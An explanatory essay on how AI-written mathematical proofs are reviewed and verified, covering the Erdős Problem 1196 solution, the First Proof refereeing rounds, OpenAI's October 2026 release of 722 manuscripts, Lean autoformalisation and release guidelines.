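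Experts are useful even where a Lean proof exists. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the disproof that has 14,831 lines, while OpenAI's complete version has 1.2 million. It is shorter because it assumes two published results, including the one from Golod and Shafarevich. Lean cannot check whether those assumptions match the published theorems, so the researchers compared them with the sources by hand.

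### Problem 1196: an amateur's proof

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or {6, 10, 15}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. The set {2, 3} scores about 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, and the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. In the 1960s Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Jared Lichtman proved the best earlier bound, which has about 1.399 in place of 1.

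Liam Price, then 23, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, and the model worked on it for 80 minutes. A discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, reproduces the prompt. The prompt told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and said that the argument might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

Price knew nothing about the problem's history. He told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He sent it to Kevin Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts, including Lichtman and Tao. The proof reached them because each person knew someone slightly better able to judge it.

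Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to understand what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. A non-specialist could easily have dismissed the text because of its poor writing, or trusted a false proof that was better written.

#### What was new

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as a random walk. The walk starts at a large number, and each step divides the current number by one of its prime-power factors, chosen with probability proportional to the logarithm of the factor's prime. From 12, the probability of dividing by 2 or by 4 is log 2/log 12 (28%) each, and the probability of dividing by 3 is log 3/log 12 (44%). These add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

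In such a walk, each number divides the one before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. A version of the walk can also run upwards from 1, and the probability that it ever visits a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). The sum of these probabilities over a primitive set cannot exceed 1, because the walk visits at most one member. This sum is also very close to the set's score, so the score can be at most slightly more than 1.

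Number theorists already knew every ingredient, and have long used the von Mangoldt weights in this walk. But earlier work on primitive sets had implicitly used a non-random walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, taking 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao told Scientific American that people who worked on the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one." According to Nature, they began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, while GPT stayed with whole numbers and left the connection to probability implicit. The experts made that connection explicit, which made the method easier to use elsewhere.

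#### What the experts and Lean added

In the paper, Price and seven coauthors used the method to give a shorter proof of Erdős's conjecture about the highest possible score (Problem 164) and to prove a corrected version of another conjecture in the field. They also settled Problem 1217, which GPT-5.4 Pro had proved in a similar run without human help. In the paper's disclosure, they list where they used AI and say that they generated and reviewed the final proofs themselves, starting from AI-written ones where appropriate.

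Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to put a version of the proof of Problem 1196 into Lean, and Alexeev used Codex to do the same for Problem 164. A checker can therefore confirm both results without relying on the authors.

### Review in public

Much of this work took place in the comments on Bloom's site, where each problem has a public thread. Bloom's entry *Erdős Problem #1196* is now labelled "proved (Lean)", credits GPT-5.4 Pro and Price, and links to the paper. A claim that nobody has yet judged counts as "pending assessment". Commenters may settle it within hours, as when a reader found the old solution to Problem 333 on Christmas Day, or within days, as with Problem 728.

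A thread can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and it records their mistakes. One commenter on Problem 1196 was surprised that removing single primes instead of prime powers made the random walk less likely to visit numbers with repeated prime factors, and called it a probability paradox. Another explained that each walk has many possible patterns of visits, and that the odd behaviour came from choosing the one with a neat formula. The first commenter agreed that this resolved it. In another discussion, Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument by Wouter van Doorn, but was persuaded that there was none. An expert's objection is therefore worth answering if you can explain precisely why the step is sound.

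Because Price had shared a link to his conversation with the model, commenters could also look for the source of the idea. They found no mention of the von Mangoldt function in the published summary of the model's reasoning. Someone then asked the model to audit its own reasoning, but another participant found its answer inconclusive on the most important steps.

A weakness of public review is that it depends on who happens to be interested. Problem 1196 attracted leading specialists because they had tried to solve it and the method surprised them. A correct solution to an obscure problem may receive no comments, and a lack of comments doesn't mean that anyone has read the proof and found nothing wrong.

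### First Proof: refereeing under controlled conditions

The best measurements of how experts judge AI proofs come from First Proof. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try ten unpublished research problems, and the organisers did not enforce rules or grade the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that the company used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts at some problems. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit.

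Recruiting 30 referees, three for each problem, took several rounds of invitations. The referees judged 39 solutions instead of 40 because one system produced no answer to one problem. Two or three referees judged each solution, which they knew only by a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into a single decision. The table shows the counts of these decisions for each system.

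| AI system | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Only the first two grades counted as a pass. Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed more than six. Momus's developers reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

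#### Disagreement and time

Referees often differed on details. One thought a solution was essentially flawless while another wanted minor revisions, and on a different solution they debated whether a serious gap called for rejection or major revisions. Barkallah and colleagues later used the reports to build a test for AI reviewers. They excluded one error-prone system, which would leave 29 solutions if that system was Momus, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 that remained, 13 were flawed and three were correct.

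This doesn't mean the referees disagreed about validity nearly half the time. The editors failed exactly 13 solutions from the other three systems. If these are the same 13, all the disagreement was about solutions that passed, and may mostly have been about whether they needed minor revisions.

Referees can also agree and still be wrong. Nobody planted errors in the solutions to see how many the referees would miss, so First Proof measures how well AI systems satisfy experts, not how often experts are wrong.

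Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how long the referees spent on each report, but their schedule allows a rough estimate. The referees met for two days, for a total of 60 working days, and wrote between 78 and 117 reports. If they did all the reading at the meeting, each report took between half and three quarters of a working day on average. The referees had advantages that someone reading a proof of an open problem lacks, including a human solution for comparison and solutions of at most 12 pages.

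#### The third round

In October 2026, 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems. A wrong answer could now earn a negative score, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no good answer. Jiang and colleagues note that the test therefore takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. They count a problem as solved if the reviewers' average score for correctness was at least 0.5. By that measure, ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none. Because the problems and the scoring had both changed, Jiang and colleagues advise against combining these results with those of the second round.

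Writing and citation had improved less than correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which is built mainly on Astra, had seven, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. Astra cost $36 and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. The next round is due in January 2027.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people must repeat expert grading for every new system, but they accept that it covers mathematics that is hard to formalise.

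### Asking an expert

Experts often ignore unsolicited proofs because reading them is a poor use of their time. Of the 200 graded answers from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, 13 answered the question Erdős meant, and eight of those repeated known results. If each answer took half a day to read, all 200 would take 100 working days, or 20 days for each of the five that seemed new. An expert who receives a long AI-written proof from a stranger has no reason to expect better odds unless the sender has already done some of the checking.

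A useful message is short and contains:

- The exact statement that the proof establishes, with the date of the wording on Bloom's site and any differences from Erdős's own versions.
- An outline of half a page or less that identifies the main idea and the step where earlier attempts got stuck.
- The step you doubt, as a question with a definite answer.
- The literature you searched, including the closest earlier result.
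- Which AI systems wrote or checked the proof, and what people contributed.
- Links to the full proof and any Lean files, with the result of running Comparator.

Identifying the doubtful step matters most, because an expert may answer a question about one lemma without agreeing to referee a paper. For Aletheia's proof of Problem 652, a checker could have asked, "Does this theorem apply to circles with *k* = 2?" One commenter on Problem 1196 set out a possible extension in four steps, asked whether step three followed from the known method, and named the obstacle that worried them.

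For its public experiment in the summer of 2026, First Proof asked participants for the complete transcript of their conversation with the model, an account of all human involvement, and a record of the tokens or money they spent. A transcript helps an expert see whether the model found the idea or a person suggested it. Because a transcript can run to 50 pages, a link is better than including the full text in an email.

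The problem's thread on Bloom's site is the natural first place to ask, because its followers have chosen to read about the problem. If nobody responds, the next step is to find someone who knows the tool used in the proof's hardest step, as OpenAI did with Litt. That person's name is often in the proof's references. Carl Pomerance, for example, replied helpfully about Problem 728, whose solution used his method. A graduate student in the field may have more time than its leading expert, and can say whether the proof is worth showing to that expert.

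If no one replies, the accurate label for the proof is "unreviewed". Making the text longer or writing to more people will rarely help. A Lean proof might, because the expert then only has to check the statement and judge whether the result is new and interesting.

### Whether AI proofs should meet a stricter standard

The main argument for treating AI and human proofs alike is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Human papers contain mistakes too, including the seven *Annals* theorems that were false as published. A stricter rule for AI could also encourage people to hide their use of it. Gowers judged the unit distance paper as he would have judged a human one, and Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, said he would accept the paper for any journal.

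The argument for more scrutiny is that AI proofs are often wrong and their errors are hard to see. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared. Responsibility is also a problem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) includes the principle that "primary responsibility for correctness lies with the author", but a person who posts a proof they cannot follow cannot accept that responsibility, and neither can a language model.

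Much of the disagreement disappears once you separate the standard a proof must meet from the work needed to show that it does. In the earlier example, a reviewer's approval triples the odds that a proof is correct. If a careful human author is right nine times in ten, the odds start at 9 to 1, and one approval raises them to 27 to 1. Aletheia's answers started at 63 to 137, so they would need four independent approvals to reach that level. A Lean proof of the right statement removes the need for these extra reviews, whoever wrote it.

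Reviewing practice has sometimes been more lenient towards AI than towards humans on citations. In First Proof's second round, referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. One solution passed even though it followed an earlier paper line by line in places without citing it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this.

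Wood explains that when human authors leave out a related paper, readers assume they didn't know about it and found the idea independently. Readers can't assume this about a language model, because it is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. It is therefore reasonable to expect anyone who posts an AI-written proof to search for the sources of its main ideas, even if the proof is correct.

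## Checking hundreds of results at once

Experts review one proof at a time, and AI-written proofs now arrive in much larger numbers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used an AI model to read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share of papers that included a disclosure that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Combinatorics, which includes many Erdős problems, had the most such papers.

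Checking has not kept pace with the production of proofs. Over the whole period, AI helped to construct proofs in 1,225 papers but helped to formalise or verify results in only 427. The true numbers are probably higher, because Jin and colleagues could count only AI use that authors disclosed. Authors described 510 of the 717 named open problems they had worked on as fully resolved, and the study recorded these descriptions without testing them.

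### Twelve statements in place of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on problems on which there had been no major progress for at least a decade. Three were Erdős problems (146, 180 and 183). The manuscript has 249 pages, and all ten results have Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the main files contain no `sorry` and no added axioms.

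The release also includes a file that lists twelve main theorems, with the name and location of each formal statement and the axioms its proof uses. A checker who trusts the kernel therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had reviewed the formal version and people had not.

Problem 183 shows what reading one of these statements involves. It concerns *N* points, with every pair joined by a link in one of *k* colours. With two colours and five points, you can avoid a triangle of a single colour by drawing the sides of a pentagon in red and its diagonals in blue. With six points, you can't. The problem is how fast the threshold, the smallest number of points that forces such a triangle, grows with *k*. Astra proved that it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power *k*. A reader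 has to confirm that the Lean file defines the threshold this way and that the bound goes in the right direction, and can do both without knowing the proof.

Bloom called the results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance disproof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI put the computing cost for all ten at about $2,000. That figure leaves out the cost of training the model and the work of the researchers who turned its output into papers.

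### The October release

The next release was far larger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model to the code-sharing site GitHub. The table uses the tally that Leech and colleagues published four days later. The numbers of solutions and Lean proofs are approximate because they come from percentages.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | |
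| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those attempted |
| Described as completely solved | 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 | |

Other counts of the Lean proofs differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, put the share at about a third in November, although OpenAI had promised to add more. Sources probably differ in whether they count papers or problems and whether they include partial formalisations.

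The 17 withdrawals and repairs amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts. This is a minimum because it counts only errors found in four days. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's introduction, which warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

The number of failed attempts also affects how many published results are likely to be wrong. Suppose that the roughly 3,630 problems without a published result all produced flawed proofs, and that OpenAI's screening let through 1% of flawed proofs. About 37 of the 372 published results, or one in ten, would then be wrong. This calculation shows how strict a screen has to be when nine attempts in ten fail. It is not an estimate, because many failed attempts probably ended without any proof, and Lean screens the formalised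 results much more strictly than this.

Adamczewski and Bloom write that announced AI successes are hard to interpret partly because of undisclosed attempts, undisclosed costs and unknown amounts of human help. OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts for this release, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. But the company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't judge how much people guided the rest.

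#### The Erdős problems in the release

*OpenAI Math Collection* lists 37 combinatorics problems from the release, with 50 papers. The release also accounts for many of the 17 solved problems on Bloom's shortlist of 68.

The release had little effect on the full list at first. In Willems's snapshots, the number of solved problems rose by only 11 between August and 17 October, counting solutions from every source. Either the release contained few Erdős problems outside the shortlist, or the site had not yet processed them. Anyone checking one of these papers should look up the problem's current entry rather than rely on OpenAI's October label.

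### When one unchecked paper relies on another

A sign error led to all three withdrawals. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A reader could have checked either of those two line by line and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in a different file.

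One of the most important results in the release has the same weakness. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that the whole proof is sound is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the risk of failure is about 14% rather than 5%. A fatal error would leave the theorem unproved, but not necessarily false.

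In Lean, an unproved result would show up as an assumption in the statement or as an extra axiom, but in ordinary prose it may appear only as an item in the references. The checker can search the references for other manuscripts from the same release, and note whether the proof uses each one or only the introduction mentions it. They should then do the same for those manuscripts, because if two papers rely on each other for the same step, neither has proved it.

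Dates are also worth comparing, because repairing a paper may slightly weaken its theorem, and papers that quote the old version may then claim too much. The file for one of the two supporting results is dated 7 October, a day later than the file that relies on it.

### Translating proofs into Lean automatically

The main response to the growing number of proofs is autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. A single theorem can require hundreds of lemmas, and a small change to one definition can break proofs thousands of lines away. The statement can also change during translation, so that the system validly proves something slightly different from the original.

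Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, divide the work among several AI agents, all of which use GPT-5.5:

1. **Plan.** One agent reads the paper and a list of target theorems, which people supply. It writes a Lean file that states every lemma, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
2. **Review the targets.** Another agent compares each main theorem in the file with the supplied version. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything. Nobody starts on the proofs until this review finds no faults.
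3. **Prove.** Other agents take one lemma each, starting with those that depend on nothing unproved. Each agent first checks whether the lemma says what later steps need, then looks for a quick counterexample, and only then writes a proof. It can't change the lemma's statement.
4. **Repair.** If a lemma turns out to be false or badly stated, a further agent corrects it, along with any others that the correction affects.

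An ordinary program, rather than an AI agent, decides whether to accept each change. It compiles the file and rejects any lemma that no later result uses, because unused lemmas suggest that the system has gone off topic.

In one case, an agent substituted particular values into a lemma about the tail of a series and got 1 ≤ 0, so the lemma needed another condition. A person can do the same test by hand.

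The system translated two papers that cover four Erdős problems. The working times leave out waiting for the automatic checks.

| Problems | Target theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1051 and generalisations | 4 | 111 | 11 h 38 min | $257 |
| 1196 | 1 | 44 | 11 h 33 min | $189 |
| 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | 40 h 43 min | $624 |
| Total | 7 | 258 | | $1,070 |

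That is about $153 per target theorem. In the first run, 14 of the 58 agents assigned to prove a lemma failed to produce an acceptable proof. Aristotle, the commercial system that formalised the solution to Problem 728, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The researchers had adjusted their system after watching earlier runs stall. Other AI systems had already formalised Problems 164 and 1196, but Problem 1217 and the generalisations of Problem 1051 were new to Lean.

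#### A statement that was true for the wrong reason

The most instructive error concerned Problem 1196, which puts an upper limit on the sum of an infinite series. Lean assigns the value 0 to any series with no finite sum. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so in Lean its sum is 0, and the statement "the sum is at most 1" is true. The system detected this defect in the first formal version of Problem 1196.

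Zhang and colleagues describe the repair as an added hypothesis that the series converges. A checker should look at where such a condition appears, because it helps only if the theorem proves convergence as part of its conclusion. Assuming convergence is no improvement, since divergent series satisfied the old version automatically.

Of the 200 answers graded in Google DeepMind's study, 13 answered Erdős's questions. Requiring a Lean proof would rule out only some of the other 187, because 50 of them were valid proofs of the wrong statement. They also write that a Lean proof rules out all 187, which is too strong.

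#### Newer systems

Autoformalisation improved quickly during 2026. In May, Meta published what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports they were full of errors. On 9 November Anthropic announced that it could now formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days.

In November, the company Axiom Math announced four large formalisations within days of one another. One was the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. Independent experts said they were satisfied with the results. Axiom reported that the work uncovered 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. These errors make OpenAI's 14 repaired proofs seem less alarming, since human authors also make many fixable mistakes.

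### What to check first

A checker who can't read everything should read formal statements before proofs. For example, the October release includes a theorem that the zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, is never zero at a point whose real part is above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check of the proof, so after reading those nine lines, a checker's main remaining worry is an error in the kernel.

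Results that others depend on should come next. At least four other papers in the release cite the zeta theorem, so confirming its statement also helps confirm any of them that use it. For the equation theorem, it makes sense to start with the two supporting papers. If either fails, nobody needs to check the 62 pages until someone repairs that paper.

The remaining results are too many to read, but checking a random sample can show roughly how many are wrong. The sample has to be random because reviewers would otherwise pick famous or interesting results, which other people are already checking. Sampling problems is also better than sampling papers, since several papers about one problem may share the same mistake.

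Suppose a group wants to know how reliable the results are for problems without a complete Lean proof. About 216 problems fit that description, and the group can have experts review 40 of them. It numbers the problems, has a computer pick 40 at random, and sends the reviewers everything each proof relies on. The reviewers find serious errors in three of the proofs.

Three flawed results out of 40 is 7.5%, which suggests about 16 among the 216. But the sample could have included unusually many or few flawed results by chance, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 41. Even if the reviewers had found no errors, there could still be as many as 14 flawed results. A sample of this size can distinguish a mostly sound collection from a mostly unsound one, but it can't show whether a particular unread result is correct.

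The group can also use the 40 expert verdicts to test an AI reviewer, by giving it the same proofs and counting how often it agrees with the experts. This would show how often the reviewer rejects sound proofs, but the three flawed proofs are too few to show much about how often it misses errors. The group can then use the reviewer to decide which of the other 176 proofs to send to experts first.

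The 156 problems with a complete Lean proof need a separate sample, because what needs checking there is whether the formal statement is right. A non-specialist can do much of this checking. According to the count on Buzzard's blog, in roughly 12% of the papers with Lean code the formal statement is not the main theorem, so even a sample of 30 would probably contain a few such cases.

### Rules for releasing results

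An international group of mathematicians wrote the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics after a workshop in 2025, and published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and Tao and Buzzard are among the signatories. As noze summarises it, the declaration warns of five risks:

- AI systems produce convincing proofs with nearly invisible errors.
- They use earlier work without citing it.
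- Mathematicians come to depend on closed systems and expensive computing.
- Companies announce results in blog posts instead of journals.
- People choose questions because they suit automation rather than because they are deep.

A smaller group has since issued more specific guidelines. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, published them a week before the October release, after hearing from hundreds of researchers. OpenAI calls the group independent, although TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company helped assemble it.

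OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice. It set up procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, and published the Lean proofs, the ten reasoning summaries, and figures for computing costs and attempts. It also says it is still looking for a community-run place to host the papers that would meet the guidelines, so the GitHub repository presumably doesn't meet all of them.

OpenAI rejected one of the group's recommendations, that it "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." It replied that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for scientists, and said that it is working towards releasing the model behind the October results. Anyone can use Lean to check the validity of a proof from a secret model, but only the company can repeat the attempt or search the model's logs for an uncited source.

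Citations remained a problem after the release. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations." They set up a public repository where volunteers can rewrite the papers, invited students and enthusiasts as well as professors to join, and asked for reviewers in each subject area. A non-specialist could contribute by checking references or marking where an explanation stops making sense.

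### Whether to publish before checking

The best argument for publishing early is that a company can't recruit enough reviewers to check hundreds of papers privately. The low estimate for First Proof was half a working day per report. At that rate, three referees for each of 372 problems would need 558 working days in total. The real figure would be much higher, because First Proof's estimate was for solutions of at most 12 pages. Publication lets everyone check the papers at the same time. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty papers within a day, although outside readers may not have been the ones who found the error.

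Secrecy also wastes other people's time. While OpenAI was preparing its August release, the mathematician Shuoxing Zhou independently found a counterexample to one of the ten conjectures, partly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had held its results back for a year of review, more people might have spent months on problems that already had solutions.

On the other hand, early publication leaves the checking to people who never agreed to do it. The volunteers who are rewriting OpenAI's papers are doing work that a journal would have required the authors to do. If an unchecked claim is wrong, it can also discourage people from working on a problem that is still open, and other papers may build on it before anyone finds the mistake.

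These objections are weak for a result with a Lean proof and a short, readable statement, because a reader can check it in an afternoon. They are much stronger for the 216 problems (58%) that had no complete Lean proof. At LeanMarathon's average cost, formalising one main theorem for each of them would take about $33,000. The cost could be far higher, since LeanMarathon depends on Mathlib already covering the subject, and the unit distance disproof needed 1.2 million lines. But by Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate, OpenAI spent $100 to $1,000 finding each result, so in well-covered subjects a formal proof may cost about as much as the discovery. In those subjects, a developer has little excuse for publishing the paper before the Lean proof.
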